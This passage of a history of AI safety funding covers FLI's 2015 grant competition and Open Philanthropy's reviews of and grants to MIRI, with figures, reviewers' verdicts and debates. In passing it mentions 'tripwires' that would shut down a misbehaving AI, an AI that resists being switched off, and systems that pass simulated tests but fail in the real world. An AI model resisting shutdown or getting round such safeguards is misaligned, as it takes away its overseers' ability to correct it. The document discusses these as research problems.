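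By 2010, FQXi had a two-step application procedure. Foster (2010), in *(Guest Post) FQXi*, told physicists that the first proposal required little more than a one-page summary and a rough budget. A panel of outside experts then decided who should write a full proposal. The money came from a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity where the donor recommends grants but the charity legally makes them.

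FLI's call repeats much of FQxI's 2013 call almost word for word, as a comparison with Mladiinfo's *Call for Proposals, Physics of Information* shows.

| | FQxI, 2013 | FLI, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Money available | About $3 million | About $6 million |
| Longest project | Two years | Three years |
| Criteria | Relevance (topical, foundational and unconventional) and impact per dollar | Topicality and impact per dollar |
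| First proposal | Summary of 300–500 words, budget of up to 200 words, CV | The same, with up to 1,000 words for centres |
| Full proposal | Up to 15 pages, with three suggested referees | The same, with up to 20 pages for centres |

The eight factors in FLI's list are also in the physics call, with small changes. FLI also kept a mistake from that call, which refers to criteria in Section III. FLI's call says that reviewers will judge full proposals by the criteria in Section III, but its criteria are in Section II, and Section III describes how to apply. Another version of FLI's call, on its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page, invites applicants to look at projects from "prior Large Grant programs". FLI had never run one, but "Large Grants" was FQxI's name for its main programme.

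Both organisations also held their donor-advised funds at the same charity, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. FQxI's *FAQs* set the same 15 per cent limit on overhead.

FQxI normally recommended that grants pay for only 15 to 40 per cent of a researcher's time, because it worried that full-time work on unconventional questions could hurt a scientist's chances of promotion. FLI had no such rule and was willing to pay the salaries of students and postdoctoral researchers.

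FLI saved time by copying a tested procedure, but the procedure was meant for physicists. Open Philanthropy later thought that FLI should have taken more advice from people with experience of funding calls in AI. Some applicants, for example, had not understood which kinds of research were eligible.

### From first proposals to the June panel

Applicants had 38 days, until 1 March, to submit an initial proposal. NSF allows at least 90 days but requires much longer proposals. About 300 applied, asking for about $100 million in total. By 30 March, FLI had invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals, according to *AI grant results* (Tegmark 2015). It generally gave the others little feedback.

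The first-round reviewers were experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors, and FLI kept their names secret. According to the annual report, there were 16 grant reviewers. If they split 300 applications equally, with one reader per application, each would have read about 19. The review cost at most 2 per cent of the $2.9 million that FLI spent in 2015, or less than $60,000.

Full proposals were due on 17 May. FLI sent them to outside experts, and a review panel met in late June to rank them and adjust their budgets. FLI announced the results on 1 July, just over five months after the call. Its donor-advised fund then had two months to check the recipients before the planned payment date of 1 September, according to FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015).

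### The awards

The panel chose 37 teams, about 12 per cent of the applicants and about half of those who had reached the second round. FLI planned to award them about $7 million, or 7 per cent of the money requested. The share of money was smaller than the share of applicants because the average award was about $190,000, while the average request was about $333,000. Without the single large grant for a centre, the average award would be much lower.

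| Type of award | Number | Recommended total | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 32 | $4,756,023 | 71% |
| Centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |
| All awards | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% |

FLI has published different totals for the programme. Its annual report gives $7.1 million, close to the $7,186,000 available after Open Philanthropy added to Musk's $6 million. The recommended amounts in the same report add up to $6.7 million, and FLI's later page on the programme gives $6.5 million.

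The later page does not give a reason for the lower figure, but the way FLI paid the grants may explain it. *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) described the teams only as "recommended for funding", and longer projects received their money one year at a time. A committee reviewed each team's annual report before the next payment. FLI had told applicants that the committee would probably cut some grants, end others and offer some teams more. If the cuts were slightly larger than the increases, the total could have fallen from $6.7 million to $6.5 million.

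Bostrom's group at Oxford received the centre grant, for the joint centre with Cambridge. Stuart Russell, at Berkeley, received the largest project grant, $342,727, to study how AI systems could come to share human values. Owain Evans, at Oxford, received $227,212 for related work on algorithms that infer what people want from their choices. Existing algorithms assumed that people always chose well, and Evans wanted ones that would allow for procrastination, impulsiveness and poor planning.

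Some of the winners disagreed about how to make AI safe. Benja Fallenstein, at MIRI, received $250,000 to look for mathematical foundations for reliable AI. Ramana Kumar, at Cambridge, received $36,750 to build a simple model of an agent that must prove a change to itself is safe before making it. Bas Steunebrink, at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, thought proofs of this kind ran into paradoxes and depended on unrealistic assumptions. His project received $196,650 to test self-improving systems through experience, by letting them make small, reversible changes and keeping the ones that worked.

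Funding a variety of approaches made sense when nobody knew which would matter. Open Philanthropy was also pleased that the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing AI safety community.

### Overhead, instalments and small budgets

Because FLI limited overhead, its grants left more money for research than government grants of the same size typically would. If the limit applied to direct costs, as FQxI's does, a $250,000 grant left about $217,000 for research. At a university with a 60 per cent overhead rate, a government grant would have needed to be about $348,000 to leave the same amount.

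But the university would receive about $33,000 for its buildings and administration instead of $130,000. Some applicants did not know whether or when to negotiate this with their employer. FLI offered to find another organisation to administer the grant if a university objected. Two of the winners, Long Ouyang and Kaj Sotala, appear on FLI's list under Theiss Research, which several of FQxI's physicists had also used.

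Musk's condition that FLI spend the $6 million evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, caused more trouble, because applicants could propose projects of one, two or three years and mostly wanted the same amount each year. If the panel had spent $1 million on one-year projects, only $1 million would have remained in the first year for three-year projects. Those would have cost $1 million in each of the next two years as well, so FLI would have used $4 million and had $2 million left with no projects to spend it on.

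Open Philanthropy's money did not have this restriction, so it could pay for the shorter projects. Its programme officer, Howie Lempel, also helped redesign the budgets of some grants, in some cases spreading a one- or two-year project over three years. Open Philanthropy estimated that about ten projects would have lost some of their value without this work. Paying in yearly instalments still made it harder for the winners to plan, hire and get their universities' approval.

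FLI pressed hardest for smaller budgets after the first round. The call had described project grants of up to $500,000, but FLI told finalists by email that it expected $250,000 projects to do much better than $500,000 ones, and $100,000 projects to do better still. "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget", it wrote. It added that a team with a small grant might win a larger one later.

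The results were consistent with this advice. Ten of the 32 project grants were below $100,000, the lower end of the range in the call, and half were for $125,000 or less. One of the smaller grants, for $49,310, went to Katja Grace's project on forecasting AI. Together with $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute, it paid for one part-time researcher for a little over a year, some workshops and a website (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*).

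Small grants allowed FLI to support many approaches, but they also gave applicants less reason to write a 15-page proposal. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing. Those applicants stayed in, but some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason, although it did not get the chance to ask those teams.

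It also thought the withdrawals might partly explain why the winning projects included little work on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Fuxin Li's $121,642 project at Georgia Tech, on predicting when a deep network will be wrong, was an exception. The gap was serious because deep learning has since produced the most capable AI systems.

### Open Philanthropy's contribution

Open Philanthropy followed the competition from the start, partly because it wanted the academics who applied to feel that applying had been a good use of their time. Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million was not enough to fund all the promising proposals. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million more.

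Open Philanthropy settled on a final sum of $1,186,000 after its representatives attended the June panel meeting, so that FLI could fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimated that about eight of the 37 projects would otherwise not have been funded. If all the extra money went to those eight, they received about $148,000 each, almost exactly the average project grant.

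The extra money may have made fewer than eight additional projects possible, because the panel might otherwise have funded some of the eight by cutting other teams' budgets. Open Philanthropy also thought it fairly likely that some of the competition's winners could have found money elsewhere. It still considered the grant worthwhile, because rejecting talented applicants might have put them off AI safety altogether.

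Amodei influenced the choice of projects more directly, as a member of the review panel. In the first round he argued for 11 proposals that Open Philanthropy thought would probably not have advanced without his support. Ten of them advanced. Of those ten, four won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two were either rejected or withdrawn.

Four out of ten is slightly below the success rate in the second round as a whole, which was about half. Proposals that the first reviewers would probably have turned down therefore succeeded nearly as often as the ones they liked. The sample is small, and Amodei's membership of the panel may have helped, but the result suggests that the first round, in which reviewers read only a short summary, a budget and a CV, eliminated some good projects.

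The partnership was sometimes difficult. FLI gave Open Philanthropy an estimate, based on a poll of the reviewers, of how many first-round proposals were high-quality. When Open Philanthropy read the proposals, it found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied. FLI was trying to raise money from Open Philanthropy while helping it judge the applicants, some of whom had personal ties to Open Philanthropy's staff. FLI therefore had a reason to make the proposals look good as well as a duty to point out their weaknesses.

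Open Philanthropy blamed itself for a misunderstanding over the public announcement, which came sooner than it expected. It also decided to ask people in the relevant academic field to check messages to applicants before they went out in future competitions. Someone who knew how AI researchers plan their budgets might have reworded FLI's email to the finalists.

### What the projects had produced by 2017

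By April 2017, about a year and a half into the projects, FLI reported 43 peer-reviewed papers. The winners had also organised or taken part in 87 workshops.

A count of papers shows that academics were working on the subject, but not whether the work was useful. Open Philanthropy gave a rough opinion of the projects without naming most of them:

- Four seemed particularly likely to help the field grow.
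- Nine others were promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and would probably not have happened without the competition.
- Six were on policy and strategy. It would probably not have funded them, and some might have happened anyway.
- Eight went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway.
- Two went to the Center for Applied Rationality and a summer programme it ran, both of which Open Philanthropy later supported directly.

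These groups cover at most 29 of the 37 projects. Open Philanthropy had little confidence in the opinions because it had not studied the projects in depth. The opinions also came largely from Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition and had since joined Open Philanthropy's staff. Of the eight projects that received grants because of the extra money, six had gone fairly well after a year and two had made less progress than expected.

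Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some researchers would describe a project as AI safety and then do what they had already planned. FLI's rule against "fishing for money" was meant to prevent this, but it is hard to enforce. A computer scientist who already works on making software reliable can describe that work as a contribution to safety without saying anything false, and reviewers cannot easily tell what they would have done without the grant.

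The small budgets may have made this more likely. Many of the projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. A team with so little money would often have needed to combine it with other grants, which is easier when all the grants pay for similar work.

The competition may also have influenced public funders. An NSF official contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell then argued for including language like FLI's in an NSF call for proposals. Open Philanthropy thought a DARPA programme on AI systems that can explain their decisions might also be connected, but had no direct evidence. If FLI helped bring government money into the field, this could eventually matter more than the 37 projects. Open Philanthropy's grant would deserve little of the credit, however, because the competition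 would have gone ahead without it.

Lempel thought the benefits of taking part justified the money, but he was less sure they justified the large amount of time he spent on it.

### Later rounds and the fellowships

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched* that it would spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's programme on the areas that turned out to be most promising. A second round followed in 2018. Open Philanthropy also gave FLI $100,000 in general support, mainly to organise and administer a further call for technical research. FLI's volunteers had mostly done this work unpaid in 2015.

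In July 2021 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced a much larger programme, worth $25 million over several years. The money came from Vitalik Buterin, who had made his name in cryptocurrency, and from supporters of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. FLI's *Finances* describes Buterin's donation that year as unconditional, so the institute did not have to divide the money as it had divided Musk's.

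In 2015, FLI called only for work on AI, with the aim of making it "robust" and "beneficial". The programme it announced in 2021 covered existential risk in general, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, as well as anything that would improve or damage cooperation between countries. FLI planned a series of competitions for projects and for fellowships, and did not accept applications outside them.

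The best-known part is the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, for doctoral students who work on existential risk from AI. Each fellowship covers tuition and fees for five years, with a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada and $10,000 for research expenses. Even without tuition and fees, a fellowship provides $210,000 over five years, more than each of 26 of the 32 project grants in 2015. It can therefore support a student's whole doctorate, which many of the earlier grants could not.

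FLI also defined the subject more strictly. Research on making AI generally more competent or on preventing car accidents does not count unless it belongs to a coherent plan for reducing existential risk. In 2015, FLI had given a driverless car's choice between injury and expensive damage as an example of a suitable topic. The new definition makes it harder to relabel existing work, though a student can still write a plan to satisfy it.

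Under the most unusual condition, fellows must agree that if they join certain AI companies within two years after the fellowship ends, they will give half of their gross pay, including bonuses and stock options, to a charity acceptable to both them and FLI. The condition covers companies that are racing to build AGI and not pushing for strong, binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded xAI, and Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic, both influenced the 2015 competition.

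FLI says it wants a research community without financial conflicts of interest, and believes that moving to such a company is bad for humanity even if the person joins a safety team. Fellows have to confirm that they know FLI's view, but not that they share it. The two-year limit applies to when a fellow takes the job, and the agreement does not say how long the donations must continue. The condition could discourage good applicants, since some safety research requires access to the companies' models.

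The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists eight doctoral fellows for 2022, three for 2023 and two each for 2024 and 2025. The most recent deadlines were in November 2025 for doctoral students and January 2026 for postdoctoral researchers. FLI then announced in *Fellowships* that it would take no applications in the autumn of 2026 while it reconsidered the programme's direction, and it has not said when applications might reopen.

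## Expert review of a single institute: GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and MIRI

A donor considering the Singularity Institute, which became MIRI in 2013, had to judge one organisation whose research few outsiders understood, whereas FLI's reviewers could compare hundreds of proposals. Karnofsky's first public verdict on the institute, given in 2010 when he was running GiveWell, was unfavourable. Ten years later Open Philanthropy, which he went on to lead, was funding more than half of the institute's budget.

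### GiveWell's first assessment

In GiveWell's short blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and possible benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the institute was a strong choice for a donor.

In the comments he defended this view against Nick Beckstead, who six years later led Open Philanthropy's investigation of MIRI. Beckstead compared supporting work on existential risk to voting. In some American swing states a voter has roughly a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet voting can be reasonable because so much depends on the result. By the same reasoning, Beckstead argued, a one in 10 million chance of lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth funding. He added that people who cannot give an exact probability may still be confident that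 it is above some low threshold, such as one in a million.

Karnofsky replied that small probabilities alone did not bother him. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures, but he could not comfortably place the institute's chance of success above any threshold. He also noticed that most arguments for existential risk charities would sound equally good whatever the facts about the project and its staff. This was a fair complaint, since a donor choosing between two institutes needs a reason that applies to only one of them.

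When Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, they had no immediate plans for more money, so he wondered whether to tell existing donors to keep supporting it (a "hold", in an investor's terms) or to stop (a "sell").

Karnofsky then talked to Jaan Tallinn. In the conversation, which GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn said he would like the institute to develop safety tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an advanced AI if it stopped behaving as expected. He admitted that such tools were hard to value because nobody knew how far away such an AI was. Karnofsky answered that this was exactly his issue. He wrote on GiveWell's blog that by January 2012 the institute's representatives were implying that they could use more money after all, but had shown no interest in explaining how.

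### The 2012 critique and the institute's replies

Karnofsky at first thought he was unqualified to judge the institute's ideas. By May 2012, after long discussions with its supporters and other people he considered well informed, he was ready to try. He posted a critique on LessWrong that made three objections to the case for Friendly AI research.

Karnofsky argued that even an AI with carefully designed goals would probably be disastrous. He put the chance of a catastrophe above 90 per cent even if the institute had a formal argument that its AI was safe and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. Cryptographers often prove that a system is secure and later find that the proof, or its definition of security, was wrong. They have had decades to learn from such mistakes, whereas the builders of a very powerful AI might have no opportunity to experiment.

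He also accused the institute of ignoring a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to follow it. An "agent" would do the same calculation and then act on the result itself. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action. If so, the institute was encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind.

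Finally, he expected specialised software to change the world so much before anyone built AGI that a theory written in 2012 would be useless. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would be essentially irrelevant.

Karnofsky was equally critical of the organisation. He wrote that the institute had few clear goals by which to measure it, and that its staff spent more time writing about rationality than working on AI. He still saw no achievements to support their apparent belief that they were unusually rational. The 2009 theft, which had cost more than a fifth of that year's budget, also troubled him. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a donor-advised fund and wait for better opportunities.

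Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of reply if the institute officially approved them. This encouraged the institute to select its best arguments, and meant he did not have to answer every commenter on the forum.

Muehlhauser, who had seen a draft, agreed with the complaints about the institute's past competence. He said the remaining objections were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, he described phoning the institute's advisers after he became executive director. Most told him that nobody there had asked for their advice before. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either.

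Karnofsky took Muehlhauser's candour as a significant point in the institute's favour. But one reader concluded that if the staff had overlooked standard books on managing a nonprofit, they might also have overlooked basic knowledge when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

Other readers attacked the idea of tool AI. One argued that the mathematics of a safe tool would be hardly any easier than that of a safe agent, even if "tool" sounded less threatening. A systems administrator described how people turn tools into agents by writing a program to answer a question and, once it does so reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible. The second argument is more persuasive because it relies on ordinary experience with software and needs no theory of advanced AI.

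### Why the silence of experts stopped counting against MIRI

In 2012 Karnofsky believed that any subject as important as the institute's must have experts somewhere. He inferred that since these experts did not endorse the institute's arguments, they probably had strong objections they had not bothered to publish. By the time he wrote *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he had given up this inference.

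A longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, explains how. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on machine learning. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics or afraid of looking unserious, and he heard few concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. He skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before its publication, found its message very similar to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, the book received a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving AI the right values was a problem. None of the critics in the field used Karnofsky's own argument about tools. What he learned about the Puerto Rico conference convinced him that AI researchers had no strong unspoken objections.

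Karnofsky also became less confident in the tool argument. He now thought that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool.

He now believed that no academic field had the relevant expertise. This removed an objection to MIRI's subject, but it did not show that MIRI's research was good. It also made the research harder to evaluate, because Open Philanthropy had no recognised experts to ask.

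The funder did know some AI researchers who had thought about the risks. Two of them, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, had already debated strategy with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in a conversation that MIRI (2014) published. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians were the best people for MIRI to recruit, or that engineers had to build in safety from the beginning. Amodei asked why an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained a vision system that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky said he would accept such a component if it did not control how the AI changed itself. He was more worried that a system could pass 10,000 simulated tests and then fail because the real world differed from the simulations.

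Both men later reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy, and their doubts were already known when they began. Another reviewer, Paul Christiano, had collaborated with MIRI. In such a small field, Open Philanthropy would have struggled to find reviewers who understood the agenda and had no previous opinion of it.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy based its 2016 review mainly on five papers or results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. It asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what MIRI would gain by hiring more people. Favouring newer staff also made it less likely that Christiano would judge work he had collaborated on.

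| Result | Authors | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection in a proof-checking system | Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar | Two advisers, one outside reviewer |
| Optimal predictors (draft) | Vadim Kosoy | Two advisers, two outside reviewers |
| Inductive coherence | Scott Garrabrant and three others | Two advisers, two outside reviewers |
| Asymptotic convergence | Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor | Two advisers, two outside reviewers |
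| Logical induction (not yet written up) | MIRI researchers | Christiano and Daniel Dewey, after a presentation |

All the papers except the one on reflection dealt with logical uncertainty, which is doubt about statements that are already settled by logic but that nobody has had time to work out, such as a claim about a distant digit of π. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so each such statement must have a probability of 0 or 1, which doesn't help a real reasoner who hasn't finished the calculation.

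The coherence paper gave a method that respects known logical relationships. For instance, if two claims cannot both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1. The convergence paper gave a method that learns from patterns, so that given enough digits of π, it assigns equal probabilities to a distant digit being a 3 or a 5. The simplest ways of achieving these two aims conflicted. Logical induction, the fifth result, achieved both.

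The reflection paper was about systems that reason about systems like themselves. An AI might need to do this to check that a planned change to its own program is safe, but Gödel's theorems limit what a formal system can prove about itself. Fallenstein and Kumar showed that a useful form of this reasoning is possible in software that checks mathematical proofs. Both had won grants in FLI's 2015 competition, and Kumar's paid for follow-up work.

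The review then went through these steps:

1. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Chris Olah) reviewed the first four papers, two to each. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. It found only one person with the right background for the reflection paper.
2. Christiano and Dewey assessed logical induction on their own, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the result confidential.
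3. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and why it might make advanced AI safer. He had many conversations with MIRI's staff.
4. Beckstead asked MIRI about its management, staffing and budget.
5. Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the technical advisers met for a day to discuss the quality and relevance of the research.

*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) reproduces an email from Beckstead that shows how Open Philanthropy divided the work between outside reviewers and advisers. The outside reviewers were to consider whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and what they added to the understanding of their subject. The advisers were to say how far the papers advanced MIRI's own agenda, leaving aside the agenda's merits, and then whether more results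 of this kind would reduce the risk from AI. This division was sensible because a professor can check a proof without having an opinion about existential risk.

### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on its agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risk from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. It was less sure of the second conclusion, and some advisers thought versions of MIRI's approach could be very valuable if MIRI pursued them well. But the advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

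Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was the reflection paper, which its outside reviewer considered impressive work that relatively few computer scientists could have done. Opinions of Kosoy's draft varied widely.

According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisers thought the five results together were comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. A supervised student would have been substantially more productive. The comparison was unflattering for an institute that had spent $1.65 million in 2015, although the results were only a sample of its work and favoured newer staff.

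Soares quotes many of the individual reviews, which help explain the overall verdict. One outside reviewer of the coherence paper called its authors "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", but was enthusiastic about the general area. A reviewer of the convergence paper found several problems in the proofs and could not confirm the main result, but suspected that MIRI could repair it with considerable effort. An adviser preferred research such as double Q-learning, which corrects a common method's tendency to overestimate how well things will turn out. It had already improved the performance of working systems.

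### MIRI's predictions and reply

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares, MIRI's executive director, to predict them. Soares gave these probabilities for the outside reviewers' opinions:

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |
| Optimal predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, including the advisers' opinions |
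| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither reviewer was much impressed |
| Asymptotic convergence | 35% | 57% | 8% | One found gaps in the proofs, the other little that was new |

Soares was broadly right to expect a lukewarm reception, but he gave the reflection paper only a 10 per cent chance of the praise it received. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the convergence result incorrect. He later accepted that its proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications. He had expected outsiders to prefer another paper, on a problem in game theory, but Open Philanthropy did not include it in the review, possibly because Christiano had co-written earlier work on the same problem.

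MIRI had warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the funder could learn little from the reviews. Suppose a reviewer would praise real progress 20 per cent of the time and worthless work 10 per cent of the time. A funder who initially put the probability of real progress at 50 per cent should lower it only to 47 per cent after one unfavourable review. Further unfavourable reviews would lower it more, but they would not be fully independent evidence, because the reviewers would all lack the same background.

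But an institute with poor research could make the same argument, and a funder who always accepted it could never turn anyone down. The reflection paper also shows that an outsider could recognise good work by MIRI without long discussions.

Yudkowsky had a deeper objection to judging the papers by their difficulty. In an email that Open Philanthropy saw in part before the reviews, he wrote that progress in AI safety mainly meant clearer concepts. His example was an AI that would not resist people who tried to switch it off. The first proposal for building one had failed completely, but it turned a vague worry into a problem that researchers could work on. He expected the techniques that eventually worked to have very simple core ideas, which reviewers would think they could have invented themselves, and he saw complicated proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused.

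Soares agreed with many of the individual criticisms, including nearly all of a review that said the convergence paper added very little to what was already known. He valued the coherence and convergence papers mainly for the conflict between them, which had led to logical induction. He thought the real disagreement with the advisers was that he was more pessimistic about making powerful AI safe without a theory of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. In his view, double Q-learning was good research that the machine learning community would do anyway, so MIRI could add more by picking "low-hanging fruit on strange branches".

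This is the neglectedness argument applied to topics within AI safety. It is a reason to choose unusual questions, but the funder still needs some evidence that the answers will be useful. Soares admitted that the choice depended on mathematical intuitions that were very hard to explain.

Soares later accepted much of the blame for the failure to convince Dewey. He had answered Dewey's questions about which specific failures the research would prevent, when he should have said that MIRI did not choose its topics that way. Halfway through the process, Dewey wrote down what he had understood so far, and Soares discovered many misunderstandings, so part of the 100 hours had been spent on an inaccurate picture of the agenda.

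One critic in the effective altruism community was not persuaded and struggled to imagine a fairer review, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before and the funder had also paid for outside experts. He thought poor research was a better explanation than poor communication, and said that blaming the reviewers' lack of understanding made MIRI sound more like a mystical tradition than a research group. He was right that few funders would have made as much effort. But a fair review could still reach the wrong conclusion if the reviewers lacked information that neither they nor MIRI knew they needed.

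### Why Open Philanthropy gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered a larger grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. MIRI's budget was then about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy declined to make the larger grant mainly because it had doubts about the research. It also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk, and that MIRI's staff had too little experience of machine learning.

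Open Philanthropy still preferred a smaller grant to no grant, partly because its own assessment might be wrong. Christiano had thought about the relevant topics longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. This may have been because he understood the problem better, or because people who choose to spend years on a topic usually find it promising to begin with. Open Philanthropy could not tell these explanations apart, but a grant would keep the research going until the evidence improved.

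The other reasons had less to do with the five papers. MIRI had written in depth about giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when very few others did, and the advisers and staff generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. MIRI's unusual pessimism added variety to a small field, and its new research programme on machine learning might turn out better than the old one. Its senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review. GiveWell sometimes paid charities for taking part in its evaluations, and Open Philanthropy thought MIRI deserved a similar payment, although this would not have justified the whole sum.

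Open Philanthropy thought it could defend giving MIRI any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 partly to signal publicly that it saw substantial value in MIRI without fully endorsing it. This was close to what it expected to recommend for strong academic researchers in the field.

Other donors may have noticed Open Philanthropy's criticism more than its grant. With four days left in its autumn fundraiser, MIRI had received about $384,000, compared with $955,000 from its fundraisers in 2015. Soares wondered whether donors expected Open Philanthropy to take over the funding, or thought it wanted them to give less. There could have been other causes, but a large funder that publishes a frank review has to consider that the review may change other donations by more than the amount of its grant.

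### The larger grants from 2017 to 2020

Open Philanthropy planned to reassess MIRI in depth after two years. It acted sooner, and its later grants for general support were much larger.

| Award | Amount | Period | Who set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Staff, after the review |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Staff, after a new opinion on logical induction |
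| February 2019, increased in November | $2,652,500 | Two years | A committee |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | A committee |

These grants came to about $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 for a project to retrain people for work on AI safety.

The change in 2017 was largely due to one reviewer. By then MIRI had written up logical induction. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) reports a very positive review from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with these qualifications who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work.

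The new review did not persuade the other advisers, and on balance their opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. But Open Philanthropy now had more reason to think that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made several more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement.

Giving so much weight to one enthusiast can be reasonable when a funder wants a few great successes and can tolerate many failures. The risk is that a funder who keeps asking will eventually find an enthusiast for almost any paper. If each qualified expert had a 10 per cent chance of being enthusiastic about a weak paper, a funder who asked ten independently would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one enthusiast. Open Philanthropy's demanding criteria reduced this risk, because few people met them.

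The critic from the effective altruism community had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable to MIRI's research. Shulman won and chose to have the money go to MIRI.

Open Philanthropy now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the funder might give more if it considered extra spending valuable enough, provided other support kept its share to no more than half. Such a limit encourages an institute to keep persuading other donors, who may notice problems the main funder has missed.

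In 2019 Open Philanthropy changed how it decided MIRI's funding. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers who read material from several organisations, discussed them and each proposed how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals to set the grants. The committee had to decide how much MIRI should receive compared with other organisations, which is a different task from checking its proofs.

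The published explanations became much shorter. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and left the amount to the committee. It gave the same explanation for the 2020 grant, which was almost three times as large. Neither page describes a new assessment of MIRI's research.

Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists $6,243,750 as Good Ventures' part of the 2020 grant. The remaining $1.46 million came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, according to MIRI (2020). Together with what remained of the 2019 award, the grant gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, or about 60 per cent of its expected budgets for 2020 and 2021. That share was above the limit of one half that MIRI had described in 2017, and it implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year,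 more than three times that of 2016.

Of Open Philanthropy's four grants to MIRI, the smallest received by far the closest published scrutiny. Open Philanthropy admitted that it vetted and oversaw these organisations less than it would have liked, and that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deep its investigations had gone. A donor who took the 2020 grant as a sign that experts now approved of MIRI's research would have been relying mostly on an unfavourable review from 2016 and one enthusiastic opinion from 2017.

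## Delegating decisions to committees and individual recommenders

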